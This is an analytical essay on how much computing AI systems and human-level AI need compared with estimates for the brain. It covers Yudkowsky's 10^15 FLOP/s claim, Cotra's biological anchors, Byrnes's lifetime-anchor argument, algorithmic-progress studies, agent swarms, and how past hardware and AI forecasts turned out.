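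These are a company's tests of its own products, and good test scores don't always carry over to ordinary work. But some of the models' abilities are hard to dismiss. In November 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, an open mathematics model that had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

AI systems also do some scientific research. In *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026), physicists had groups of AI agents search for ways to make an exotic state of matter more stable. The agents were language models that use software to pursue a goal. In the smallest group, the typical agent worked for more than eight hours. The agents made useful discoveries and built on each other's results. However, the physicists chose the problem and supplied the tools, so the experiment did not test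 whether an AI can find a good research question.

Reliability is a clear weakness. Mistral Large 4 completed 41 per cent of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. The preview version scored 28 per cent three weeks earlier. Test designers choose difficult tasks, so the score does not mean that the model fails at most everyday work. But an assistant that abandons or botches long tasks this often needs someone to check the results.

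Unlike people, the models also do not learn while they work. A model can use whatever is in its current text, which may be a million tokens long, but its parameters stay the same while it runs, so it keeps none of that information afterward. *DeepSeek-V4* mentions learning during use only as a future possibility.

More computing alone would probably not solve this. Training adjusts a network with a backward pass, which takes about twice as many FLOP as the forward pass that produces a token. If Mistral Large 4 adjusted itself after every token, it would need about three times as much computing, or 1.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s at 50 tokens a second, which is still far below 10^15. The harder problem is finding a method that adds new skills without damaging old ones.

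Large language models also lack physical skills. Even a model that can explain how to load a dishwasher needs a robot that can see, balance and grip to load one. Shiller thinks affordable household robots could soon be common, but he considers progress in robotics hard to predict. The models in the table do not control bodies, so their FLOP counts do not show how much computing is needed to control one.

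Whether the models are "reasonably intelligent" depends on which of Yudkowsky's possible meanings we use. They know far more than any one person and write better code than most people, so they seem to reach at least the level of "a lot dumber than human" that he gave to a seed AI in 1999. They still fall short of an ordinary adult, who can learn a new job over several months while running a household.

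### Longer reasoning and groups of agents

A model can also use more computing by running longer. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. This increases the total number of FLOP, but the rate stays the same as long as the model writes at the same speed. Running several attempts at once and choosing the best one increases both the total and the rate.

The table shows this calculation for a model the size of Mistral Large 4 that writes 50 tokens a second. The numbers of tokens, attempts and agents are only examples.

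| Way of working | Tokens written | Time | Total FLOP | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A direct answer | 300 | 6 seconds | 3 × 10^13 | 5 × 10^12 |
| An answer after long reasoning | 30,000 | 10 minutes | 3 × 10^15 | 5 × 10^12 |
| 32 such attempts at once | 960,000 | 10 minutes | 10^17 | 1.6 × 10^14 |
| 48 agents | 26 million | 3 hours | 2.6 × 10^18 | 2.4 × 10^14 |

Reasoning at length and then choosing among 32 attempts takes about 3,000 times as many FLOP as answering directly. Even so, the 48 agents together use less than 10^15 FLOP/s. Reaching that rate would take 200 agents, all writing constantly. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s would perform about 10^19 FLOP in three hours.

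The table leaves out the computing used for attention and for processing what the agents read. If each of the 48 agents also read half a million tokens of files and search results, the total would almost double. Agents that mostly read could use much more, since a computer can process input far faster than it generates output.

Engineers can organise such groups in different ways. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines an agent swarm as one coordinating model that splits up a task, creates other agents to work on the parts at the same time, and puts together their results. In the physics experiment, the agents in a swarm shared their findings, while two others worked alone with the same instructions and tools. The swarms did better. But adding more agents did not always help, as the best scores show (a score of 1 would mean no strong result):

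| Agents in the swarm | Language model 1 | Language model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.06 | 16.29 |
| 18 | 10.56 | 15.62 |
| 48 | 10.76 | 16.05 |

With the first model, going from 5 agents to 18 improved the result by half, but going from 18 to 48 added almost nothing. Five agents using the second model did better than 48 using the first. Running 48 agents with the second model took roughly eight times as many total hours as running 5, but found nothing better. Each score comes from a single search, so small differences may be due to chance, but the choice of model clearly mattered more than the number of agents.

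Models also differ in how many tokens they use for the same task. Lautier reports that on coding tasks, Mistral Large 4 scored one percentage point below the Chinese model GLM-5.3 but used 47 per cent fewer tokens per task. DeepSeek's small model can match the large one on some reasoning problems by reasoning for longer. The small model uses about a quarter as many FLOP per token, so it saves computing only if it uses less than about four times as many tokens.

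### Comparing AI models with brains

In *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?*, Grace (2016) estimated how many AI minds the world's computers could run. She wrote that nobody yet knew how to turn hardware into general AI with an efficiency "above zero", so she had to base her estimate on the brain. She divided the world's computing power by published estimates for the brain, which ranged from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s. The world's computers could have run only about a hundred to a thousand minds at the median estimate of 10^18 FLOP/s, but tens of millions at the lowest.

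Ten years later, Shiller could also use language models. He wanted to estimate how many "digital minds" might exist by 2050, meaning AI systems with traits such as lasting goals, a stable personality and general intelligence. One of his methods divides the computing available for such systems by the amount each one needs. For the human brain, he used Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s. He also gave 10^14 FLOP/s for the parts that matter most to having a mind, because the cerebellum seems to contribute little and people born with half a cortex can function normally.

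For an AI, he counted 100 tokens as one second of a mind's activity. This gives 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s for Llama 2 7B, a small model with 7 billion parameters. His table puts Llama 3 405B at 8 × 10^14, almost the same as the human brain, but this is a mistake. By his own rule of two FLOP per parameter,

2 × (4.05 × 10^11) × 100 = 8.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

This is about a twelfth of the figure for the brain, and Mistral Large 4 would need about a hundredth of that figure. Shiller's estimates for a mouse are also inconsistent. His text gives 10^12 FLOP/s, because a mouse has about a thousandth as many neurons as a person, but the table gives 7 × 10^13.

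Corrections like these greatly change the estimated number of digital minds. In Shiller's middle scenario for 2030, the world's AI chips can perform 6 × 10^23 FLOP/s. A thousandth of that could run about 600,000 minds that each need 10^15 FLOP/s, 8 million the size of Llama 3 405B, or 60 million the size of Mistral Large 4. These numbers assume that chips run at their peak. At the 2.4 per cent of peak that the AMD server reached when generating text for 64 users, they would be about 40 times smaller.

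Shiller says that current models lack agency and coherence over time, but he doubts that this is because they are too simple. He notes that even small models can do many things that the cleverest animals can't, and he suspects the cause is how people design and train them. If he is right, a better model of the same size could have agency and coherence and run on far less than 10^15 FLOP/s.

Models that can program and solve hard mathematical problems already run on much less than 10^15 FLOP/s. This is good evidence for the modest version of Yudkowsky's claim, which is about an AI much less able than a person. The evidence for the stronger version, about an AI as able as a person, is incomplete because nobody can measure how much computing such an AI uses until one exists, and the abilities that current models lack might be the ones that need the most.

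The brain may need more FLOP/s than a language model because it does more, or because it learns from far less text, so the models do not show that the brain wastes computing. The reasons that Yudkowsky gave in 2000 also have little to do with how the models work. The models do not copy Calvin's columns, and their makers did not write their abilities into the code by hand but trained the network on huge numbers of examples before anyone could use it.

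## Does building such an AI take more computing than running it?

Training a large language model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, though not always more than running all the copies that people use. GPT-3 is a convenient example because OpenAI published its size and the amount of text it learned from, 300 billion tokens. In training, each token takes 2 FLOP per parameter on the forward pass and about 4 on the backward pass. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so its training took about

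(2 + 4) × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

The finished model uses 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP to write a token, so training it took as much computing as writing 900 billion tokens. One copy writing 50 tokens a second would take 570 years to produce that many, but serving ten million users 1,000 tokens each a day would produce them in three months.

### A lifetime's worth of computing

People also spend years learning before they can do skilled work. If a brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, then in about 30 years, or 10^9 seconds, it performs

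10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP.

Cotra (2020), a draft report written at Open Philanthropy and titled *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used this total as one of several yardsticks for the computing needed to train a very powerful AI. The table below compares five systems with it. The figure for AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, comes from Cotra's report. The figure for Google's language model PaLM comes from *Grokking bioanchors*, Epoch AI's summary of that report. The figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are outsiders' estimates, since OpenAI and xAI have not published their own.

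| System | Training FLOP | Time on a machine of 10^15 FLOP/s | Human lifetimes of 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, 2019 | 10^23 | 3 years | 0.1 |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 10 years | 0.3 |
| PaLM, 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 80 years | 2.5 |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 630 years | 20 |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 16,000 years | 500 |

A machine fast enough to run an AI can be far too slow to train one. To train GPT-4 in 90 days, OpenAI would have needed about 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which is 2,600 times the 10^15 operations per second Yudkowsky estimated for a seed AI.

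The last column depends on the figure for the brain. At 10^17 FLOP/s, a lifetime comes to 10^26 FLOP, so training GPT-4 took a fifth of a lifetime's computing and training Grok 4 took five lifetimes' worth. GPT-3 used less computing per word than a brain would, but it needed far more words. By Cotra's estimate, a person would need about a hundred lifetimes to read as much text as GPT-3 did.

### From a brain figure to a training requirement

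Cotra estimated how much computing it would take to train a "transformative" model with the methods of 2020. She called a model transformative if running many copies of it would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She made several estimates, which she called biological anchors, and gave the most weight to three that treat the model as an ordinary neural network about as powerful as a brain.

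She started from 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain and multiplied by ten, because she expected engineers' designs to be less efficient than evolution's. This gave 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second", the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second. For a model that reads, this is three or four words. In the neural networks of the time, the number of parameters rose roughly in step with the computing, and on that basis she gave the model about 3 × 10^14 parameters. Larger networks need more examples to learn from, so the number of parameters determines how much training data the model needs. The total is then

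training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per example × number of examples.

Cotra was least sure of the middle factor, which she called the effective horizon length. It measures how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. For a model that predicts the next word, this is clear almost immediately. For a model that must learn to pick up new skills over months or years, it may take that long to find out whether a change helped. Cotra considered everything from one second to 32 years plausible and split the range into three parts. With a typical horizon of 32 seconds, her median is 10^31 FLOP, which implies about 3 × 10^13 examples.

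| Anchor | Assumption | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human life, with an allowance for less efficient methods | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Examples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
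| Neural network, long horizon | Examples of up to 32 years | 10^38 | 20% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

She assigned the remaining 10 per cent to the possibility that all six are too low. Epoch AI's summary gives slightly different medians for the short and long horizons, 10^32 and 10^37, but a tenfold difference matters little in a table that spans 13 orders of magnitude.

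For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons, about 10^16 seconds, by the computing that all animals do at any moment. She supposed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a roundworm, performing 10^4 FLOP/s, and that 10^21 such animals were alive at a time:

10^16 × 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^41 FLOP.

Cotra raised the lifetime anchor about a thousandfold from its starting point of 10^24 FLOP, partly because existing programs needed far more experience than a person gets. AlphaStar, for example, had played for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. She also relied on a comparison in which human technologies took about 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to manufacture as their natural counterparts. She then lowered the probability of amounts of computing that companies could already afford, reasoning that someone would have trained a transformative model if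 it were that cheap. This moved the median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP.

Raising the brain figure from 10^15 to 10^17 would raise the lifetime anchor by a factor of 100. It would raise the neural network anchors by a factor of about 10,000, because a model that performs more FLOP per second also has more parameters and so needs more examples. The short-horizon median would go from 10^31 to about 10^35. The evolution anchor would hardly change if only the human figure rose, since Cotra assumed that tiny animals such as worms did most of the computing. But it would rise if each synaptic event corresponded to more FLOP than people had thought, because the figure for those animals would rise too.

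Uncertainty about the brain therefore affects estimates of training compute even more than estimates of running compute. Carlsmith's mechanistic range for the brain spans a factor of 10,000, which grows to about 100 million in the neural network anchors. The choice of horizon length adds further uncertainty. Yudkowsky attacked this whole way of forecasting in 2021.

### Could an AI learn as cheaply as a child?

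Byrnes thought that Cotra had dismissed the lifetime anchor too quickly. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), he assumed that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm that differs fundamentally from today's deep neural networks, and that people could understand this algorithm but had not discovered it yet. He did not fully believe these assumptions but wanted to see what would follow from them.

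If these claims are true, several of Cotra's objections are weak. The amount of data that deep networks need is little evidence about a different kind of algorithm, which should learn from about as little experience as a brain does. It also doesn't matter that companies could already afford 10^24 FLOP, because they can't run an algorithm that nobody has found.

Byrnes also argued that the thousandfold allowance for inefficient human engineering counts the same thing twice. Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s is already the computing a machine would need to do the brain's work. Byrnes illustrated this with energy. At 5 × 10^9 FLOP per joule, a computer doing 10^15 FLOP/s uses 200 kilowatts, which is 10,000 times what a brain uses. It would make no sense to multiply by another thousand because human technology is generally less efficient than nature. (A reader pointed out that graphics chips do far more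 FLOP per joule than this, but that doesn't affect the argument.)

He expected the right allowance to be less than one. Some circuits of perhaps 30 neurons only produce a steady rhythm, and a programmer can replace one with a single line of code that calculates a sine wave. A lifetime's learning might therefore take less than 10^24 FLOP.

Cotra estimated that 10^24 FLOP cost about $10 million in 2019. Byrnes thought there was a more than 25 per cent chance that training would cost less than this once engineers had spent some years improving the software. He expected to need only one or two complete training runs, after many smaller tests. DeepMind trained AlphaStar in 14 days, and at the same computing speed 10^24 FLOP would take 140 days. Fitting 30 years of human learning into that time would mean running it about 80 times faster than real time, which is possible only if many processors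 can share the work.

But a newborn brain doesn't start from nothing. Cotra suggested that babies may be born with some grasp of faces, the structure of language and how objects behave. That knowledge evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and a count of computing that begins at birth leaves it out.

However, evolution can't have passed on much information. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, and that describes the whole body, not only the brain, while Cotra's model has 3 × 10^14 parameters. *Biological bounds on requirements for human-level AI* treats the genome as an upper limit on the complexity of the learning algorithm that people are born with, but warns that even a simple algorithm may be very hard to find.

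Cotra had some evidence that compact designs of this kind are hard to find. A mouse's genome is about as long as a person's. She calculated that if searching among designs of that size were enough, training a model much smaller than a brain to pick up unfamiliar video games quickly should have cost only about $2 million. Researchers had tried various ways of doing this, but as of 2020 none had produced such a model.

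Byrnes's $10 million covers training the AI but not designing it. He expected people to find the design through research into how the brain works, without a search as large as evolution's. In 2000, Yudkowsky had also expected research to make such a search unnecessary, but he wanted to invent the design instead of learning it from the brain, and he expected the AI to help.

### How a seed AI was supposed to avoid the cost

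*Forecasting transformative AI* calls training "a sort of brute-force, expensive alternative to 'programming'". Nobody has to know how to do the task in enough detail to write instructions, but the computer must process a huge number of examples.

In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky denied that creating a mind was a matter of "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware". He planned to write the AI's instructions with volunteers from all over the world, who would contribute code to a shared design as others had for the operating system Linux. The first version only had to be good enough to start improving itself.

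Yudkowsky considered Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, the best existing example of a seed AI. Eurisko had produced new ideas in areas from games to the design of computer chips. Yudkowsky expected the next programs of this kind to work on software first, as intelligent debuggers and assistants for programmers. He wrote that humans have a visual cortex but no "codic cortex", so a human programmer resembles a blind painter. He hoped to complete a seed AI by 2010, or preferably by 2005. He expected to rent supercomputers for the final stage, but after the founding of his Singularity Institute in July 2000, he added a note that a seed AI might take fewer resources than he had thought.

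Nobody has built a capable AI this way, and today's systems came from large-scale training. But Yudkowsky was right that programming would be one of the first things AI was useful for, and AI companies now give their models a growing share of AI research.

This is a form of self-improvement. A seed AI would have edited its own source code, but the code that runs a language model is short, and nearly all of the model's ability is in its parameters, which nobody knows how to edit by hand. An AI of today's type can suggest a better training method, but someone then has to train another model with it. Each round of improvement therefore requires another training run, which takes a lot of computing.

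The thinking takes little computing by comparison. If 1,000 agents the size of Mistral Large 4 worked on AI research for a year, each writing 50 tokens a second, together they would use about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 1 per cent of what it took to train GPT-4. Reading files might double that. Their experiments could take much more, because the surest way to find out whether a training method works is to train a model with it.

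If AI were already improving AI much faster than people had, the abilities of new models should be rising faster too. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) looked for such an acceleration in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by combining 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability, on which GPT-4 has 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models improved by 0.35 points a year until about April 2024 and by 0.69 points a year afterwards. Models did little research on their own in early 2024, so people probably caused most of this acceleration. When Ho and colleagues applied their method to artificial data without any acceleration, it still detected one 38 per cent of the time. Their scores stop in late 2025, so they can't show what AI has contributed to research since then.

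### How fast does the computing for a fixed ability fall?

Better methods reduce the computing needed to reach a given ability. A 2024 study led by Ho found that this requirement halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a factor of nearly 3 a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this with two other estimates. A study of open models' prices also found a factor of about 3 a year, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, guessed about 4.

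Using their new scale, Ho and colleagues got a higher estimate, with the computing needed for a fixed ability falling by a factor of about 6 a year. They first measured how ability rises with computing in families of models that Meta had trained with the same methods but different amounts of computing. They then measured how much more able new models were than this relationship predicts, and attributed the difference to better methods.

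This number depends heavily on which model family is used to convert between computing and ability. The factor is 5 using the first generation of Meta's Llama models, 4 using the second, and 20 using Llama 3.1. The full range runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI (formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute), puts the factor higher still, at 16 to 60 a year for 2023 to 2025. It measures "catch-up" progress using only the models that reached a given level with the least training compute at the time, and it includes the further training that models get after learning to predict text. The result may be too high because developers may have tuned later models to the tests, and test questions tend to leak into training data over time.

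The next table applies these rates to GPT-4. Training a model as able as GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023, and a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s can do about 3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. The last column shows how long better methods would take to close this gap, a factor of about 630.

| Estimate | Computing falls each year by a factor of | Years until the machine could train GPT-4's equal in one year |
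|---|---|---|
| Ho's 2024 study | 3 | 5.9 |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 6 | 3.6 |
| Ho and colleagues, range | 1 to 50 | never to 1.6 |
| MIRI, low | 16 | 2.3 |
| MIRI, high | 60 | 1.6 |

Yudkowsky's machine could train a model like GPT-4 before the end of the 2020s under most of these rates. But the calculation assumes that methods improve just as fast for small training runs as for large ones. Ho and colleagues made the same assumption because they did not have enough data to test it.

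### Gains that appear only at large scale

Ho's 2024 study implies that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small networks with old and new methods. In these small training runs, they could account for a factor of less than 100, even after adding other researchers' estimates for improvements they had not tried.

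Most of the missing progress seems to come from one change of design. Before 2017, the leading language models were LSTMs, networks that process a text one word after another. Transformers, which can process all the words of a text at once during training, then replaced them. In the experiments, a transformer needed about an eighth of an LSTM's computing to reach a modest level of accuracy, but only a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. The advantage grows with scale. Extended to a typical large training run of 2023, of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the total comes to

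352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400.

The transformer accounts for the 352. A better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from accounts for the 3.7, and this also matters more in larger runs. All other improvements together account for the 2.6. In runs of 10^16 FLOP, the total gain may be only about 20, less than the gain from better hardware over a decade.

These results extrapolate a long way from experiments whose largest networks had fewer than 30 million parameters, so a small error in the measured trend would change the 352 a lot. The study also leaves out everything after 2023, including reasoning models. But it fits the history well, and its estimate at large scale is within a factor of about 7 of the 22,000 that Ho found by a completely different method.

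The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. A mixture-of-experts transformer is about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer at any scale. If researchers train larger ones every year, they will find that efficiency rises by 63 per cent a year compared with LSTMs but does not rise compared with ordinary transformers. Part of the apparently steady stream of new ideas may therefore be one idea from 2017, the transformer, whose benefit grows as companies spend more on computing.

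This makes seed AI look harder. A program trying to improve itself on a small machine would have to recognise good ideas in small tests, where even the transformer looks like a modest improvement. A test of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP would take a 10^15 FLOP/s machine five months. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods might do worse than others in small tests but better in large ones, and a researcher with little computing would discard them.

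### A cheap start or cheap copies?

The falling requirements apply to repeating an achievement, which is easier than achieving it first. Those who come later know that the goal is reachable and roughly which methods work. They may also be able to use the original model. In distillation, developers train a small model on the answers of a large one, and the computing counted for the small model doesn't include what was used to train the large one. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate for this reason.

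Better training data can also hide computing that was done elsewhere. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the gains may come from better data instead of new algorithms. Some of that data now comes from other models, which took computing to train and run.

There is also some evidence that a developer could start with less computing. Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods alone would raise ability by about 0.3 points a year for a developer whose computing never grew. The best models have improved by 0.55 points a year on average, so this developer would have improved about half as fast. But the 0.3 estimate could be anything from 0.1 to 0.5, and it again depends on the assumption that small developers gain as much from new methods as large ones, which the experiments with LSTMs contradict.

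On balance, the trends are much better evidence that copies of such an AI would need little computing than that building the first one would. In the first table, the training totals grew 5,000-fold between AlphaStar and Grok 4, even though methods were becoming several times more efficient each year. The leading developers used the savings to train more capable models rather than to train equally capable ones with less computing.

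These studies don't rule out the kind of discovery that Byrnes and Yudkowsky had in mind, because they all measure variations on neural networks that people already know how to train. A method that learned as efficiently as a child might need only 10^24 FLOP, a five-hundredth of what it took to train Grok 4. Training would still take about 30 years on a machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s.

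## How did forecasts based on these figures turn out?

Most forecasters of the 1990s ignored the computing needed for training. They estimated when a computer would be as fast as a brain and expected human-level AI soon after. Their hardware dates were mostly accurate, but all the dates they gave for human-level AI that have already passed were too early.

### From a brain figure to a date

Bostrom's 1998 forecast shows the method. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. To reach 10^17, his upper figure for the brain, supercomputers had to become

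10^17 ÷ (1.5 × 10^12) ≈ 67,000 times faster,

which takes 16 doublings. He considered doubling times of 12 and 18 months, which put the date between the end of 2013 and the end of 2021. The dates he gave were slightly later, 2015 and 2024. Moravec's 10^14 was only six doublings away, and for that he gave 2004 to 2008.

He meant the best supercomputer in the world, and thought people working on general AI might wait up to ten years longer for a machine that fast. He also doubted that Moore's law was a reliable guide much beyond the next fifteen years, so by his own standard even the earlier date for 10^17 was doubtful.

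In *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (2000), Bostrom used a more cautious doubling time of two years. This time he started from the 10^15 operations per second that IBM planned to reach with Blue Gene around 2005. Another factor of 100 takes 6.6 doublings, or 13 years, so he expected 10^17 before 2019.

Other forecasters made predictions about cheap computers. Moravec thought that nobody would use a supercomputer worth tens of millions of dollars to do what any person can do, so humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. He expected home computers to reach 10^14 instructions per second before 2030. In 2001 Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at 2 × 10^16 operations per second and predicted that $1,000 would buy that much in 2023.

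### How fast did computers get?

In May 2008, IBM's Roadrunner became the first supercomputer to pass 10^15 FLOP/s. Summit, also from IBM, passed 10^17 in June 2018. Both speeds come from the Linpack test, in which a computer solves a large set of equations with 64-bit numbers. In 2022 Nvidia released the H100, a single chip that performs about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers.

| Forecast | Speed | Computer | Predicted | Actual |
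|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | 10^17 | Fastest in the world | About 2021 | 2018 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^14 | Fastest in the world | 2004 to 2008 | 2005 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^17 | Fastest in the world | 2015 to 2024 | 2018 |
| Bostrom, 2000 | 10^17 | Fastest in the world | Before 2019 | 2018 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | Home computer | Before 2030 | About 2022 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 | $1,000 computer | 2023 | Not by 2023 |

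The forecasters counted operations or instructions, while the last column is in FLOP. Even if one FLOP equaled three of their operations, or a third of one, the supercomputer dates would shift by only about two years.

Bostrom's 2000 forecast was so accurate partly because two errors cancelled out. In October 2005, IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, about a quarter of the planned speed, and supercomputers reached 10^15 three years later than planned. After that, however, their speed doubled about every 17 months instead of every 24, as the forecast had assumed.

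Whether Moravec's forecast came true depends on what counts as a computer. The RTX 4090, the gaming card in Byrnes's estimate, came out in 2022 and performs close to 10^14 FLOP/s. Moravec might not have counted it, because he distinguished general-purpose speed from speed at one task. He credited Deep Blue with 3 × 10^12 instructions per second at chess but only 10^9 at anything else. A graphics card is less specialized than Deep Blue, but it is fast only when it does the same operation on many numbers at once.

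Kurzweil's forecast was off by far more. *GATE* (2025), which describes Epoch AI's model of how AI might change the economy, puts the price of an H100 at about $40,000. At that price, $1,000 buys 2.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which is 1/800 of what he predicted.

### What happened to AI?

Yudkowsky told Atkins that 10^15 operations per second should be enough for an AI, and the supercomputer Roadrunner reached that speed eight years later. This was within the five to ten years that Atkins had hoped for, but no such AI followed. Two months before Roadrunner's record, Bostrom added a note to his 1998 paper saying that general AI had apparently seen no major breakthrough. He thought there was less than a 50 per cent chance that superintelligence, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, would arrive by 2033.

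Moravec had foreseen part of the reason. Roadrunner belonged to the Los Alamos laboratory, which wanted it mainly for simulating nuclear weapons. But AI researchers would not have known what to run on it anyway, since at the time they could not get much benefit from extra computing. In a contest to predict how Netflix customers would rate films, the leading program of 2007 averaged the predictions of 107 models. Training one much larger neural network would have been simpler, but nobody yet knew how to make that work.

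Yudkowsky's own dates for AI were also too early. In September 1999, he told the Extropians list to expect the first "transhuman AIs" in 2020, along with quantum computers on people's desks. He marked both dates "CRNS", which he explained, when asked, stood for "Current Rate No Singularity". He said 2020 was when other AI researchers would get there "if I'm not running things", and that he wanted to have it done by 2005.

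These two dates are guesses about how quickly people would work out how to build an AI, and don't depend on a figure for the brain. Yudkowsky thought a brilliant person with a desktop computer could speed that work up. His prediction in a 1996 letter that the Singularity would come in 2025 did depend on such a figure. The hardware he was counting on arrived about three years early, but 2025 passed without machines taking over research and sending computing power "to infinity".

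Bostrom wrongly expected people to build AI by copying the brain's learning rules, and made what he called a wild guess that neuroscientists would know enough about these rules by 2012. He thought backpropagation, the usual way to train artificial neural networks, worked only for networks of up to a few thousand neurons. Developers have since used it to train models with more than a trillion parameters.

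Moravec's forecast came closer. He expected manufacturers to train programs on large computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's, and then copy the results into huge numbers of cheap machines. If the robot's computer runs at 10^14 operations per second, the manufacturer's runs at 10^17, which at full speed could have trained GPT-3 in about 35 days. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, two years after the Summit supercomputer passed 10^17.

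He was less accurate about the order in which abilities would arrive. He compared computing power to a flood that had covered arithmetic and was reaching chess and theorem proving. He expected it to cover movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction last, in about fifty years, or around 2048. Programs can now hold a conversation on almost any subject, but robots still have trouble with housework.

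### Yudkowsky's case against forecasting from biology

By 2021 Yudkowsky had rejected the whole method. In the essay where he called the brain inefficient, he mainly attacks forecasts of AI's arrival that are based on biology, including those he made as a teenager. He wrote the essay as a dialogue, so the replies from Moravec and from Open Philanthropy, which had published Cotra's report, are his guesses at what they would say.

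He argued that the date depends on three things: how much computing people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing an AI needs at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can extend a graph of the first, but they have no graph for the other two. People who knew nothing about design might have to repeat evolution, which one forecaster had estimated would take around 10^43 operations. People who knew enough might need less computing than a brain. We can't tell from the brain figure where we are between these extremes, or how fast we are moving.

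He compared this with predicting that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with the brain's 20 watts. That prediction is obviously silly, he said, because we know that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. He argued that they also use computation differently, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because we don't know the details.

He also doubted that methods improve smoothly enough to fit a formula. Cotra's forecast, with a median date of 2050, assumed that better methods halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years. He wrote that if this had been true in the past, someone using only pre-2017 methods could have matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with about twice the computing. Gundlach and colleagues' later comparison of LSTMs with transformers supports him, since the gain from transformers was much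 more than twofold even in small training runs.

Finally, he cited a joke by the writer Charles Platt that forecasters always put AI thirty years away. Cotra's forecast of 2050 fits exactly, and his own 1996 letter comes close, with a date 29 years ahead.

One reply is that the brain figure gives an upper limit, since a machine with that much computing could imitate a brain. Yudkowsky answered that this holds only if people have a method that works at that scale. He suspected that larger versions of GPT-3, trained the same way, would stop improving not far beyond its level. Later models were much more capable, but their makers had also changed the design and training, so this was not a clean test of his guess.

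His imagined opponents also pointed out an inconsistency. He had called Open Philanthropy's estimate both worthless and too high, but a worthless estimate could be wrong in either direction. He admitted that the objection was partly fair and separated the two claims. He thought the method provided very little information, and he had other reasons to expect AI before 2050.

### Does AI progress follow the hardware?

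Moravec's 1998 essay contains a better defence than the one Yudkowsky wrote for him. He argued that AI programs had historically improved whenever researchers got faster machines. A robot could follow a white line with a million instructions per second, and a road with 100 million. From 1960 to 1990, AI researchers had only about a million instructions per second, because their budgets shrank as fast as computers became cheaper. After that their computers doubled in speed every year, and programs soon began to read text and recognise speech.

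The economist Robin Hanson objected that Moravec had picked fields such as vision and chess, where everyone knew that speed was the problem. Many AI researchers had avoided those fields for that reason and worked on problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge, which a faster computer would not supply. Moravec answered that most human intuition is unconscious, and that reproducing it would take trillions of operations per second as well as trillions of bytes of knowledge.

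Machine learning has since supported Moravec's emphasis on computing power, because models acquire knowledge through training, which depends on computing power. But the machines of 2008 were already faster than his figure for the brain, and faster hardware helped only after researchers had found networks that kept improving as they grew. His method could not have predicted when that would happen.

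### Does the criticism apply to 10^15?

Yudkowsky's criticism applies to part of his own claim, but he did not give Atkins a date, and the criticism doesn't undermine his general view that an AI could need less computing than a brain. That view is correct if the brain is less efficient than the best possible design, which is very plausible.

The specific figure of 10^15 is harder to defend, because he supported it by appealing to Calvin's theory of how the brain works, and he later rejected that kind of inference. His later view also implies that the amount of computing an AI needs falls as people learn more. On that view, "10^15 flops or less" may be true of a design that people eventually find, but Atkins could not have used it to tell whether they would find one within ten years.

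### The brain figure in current models

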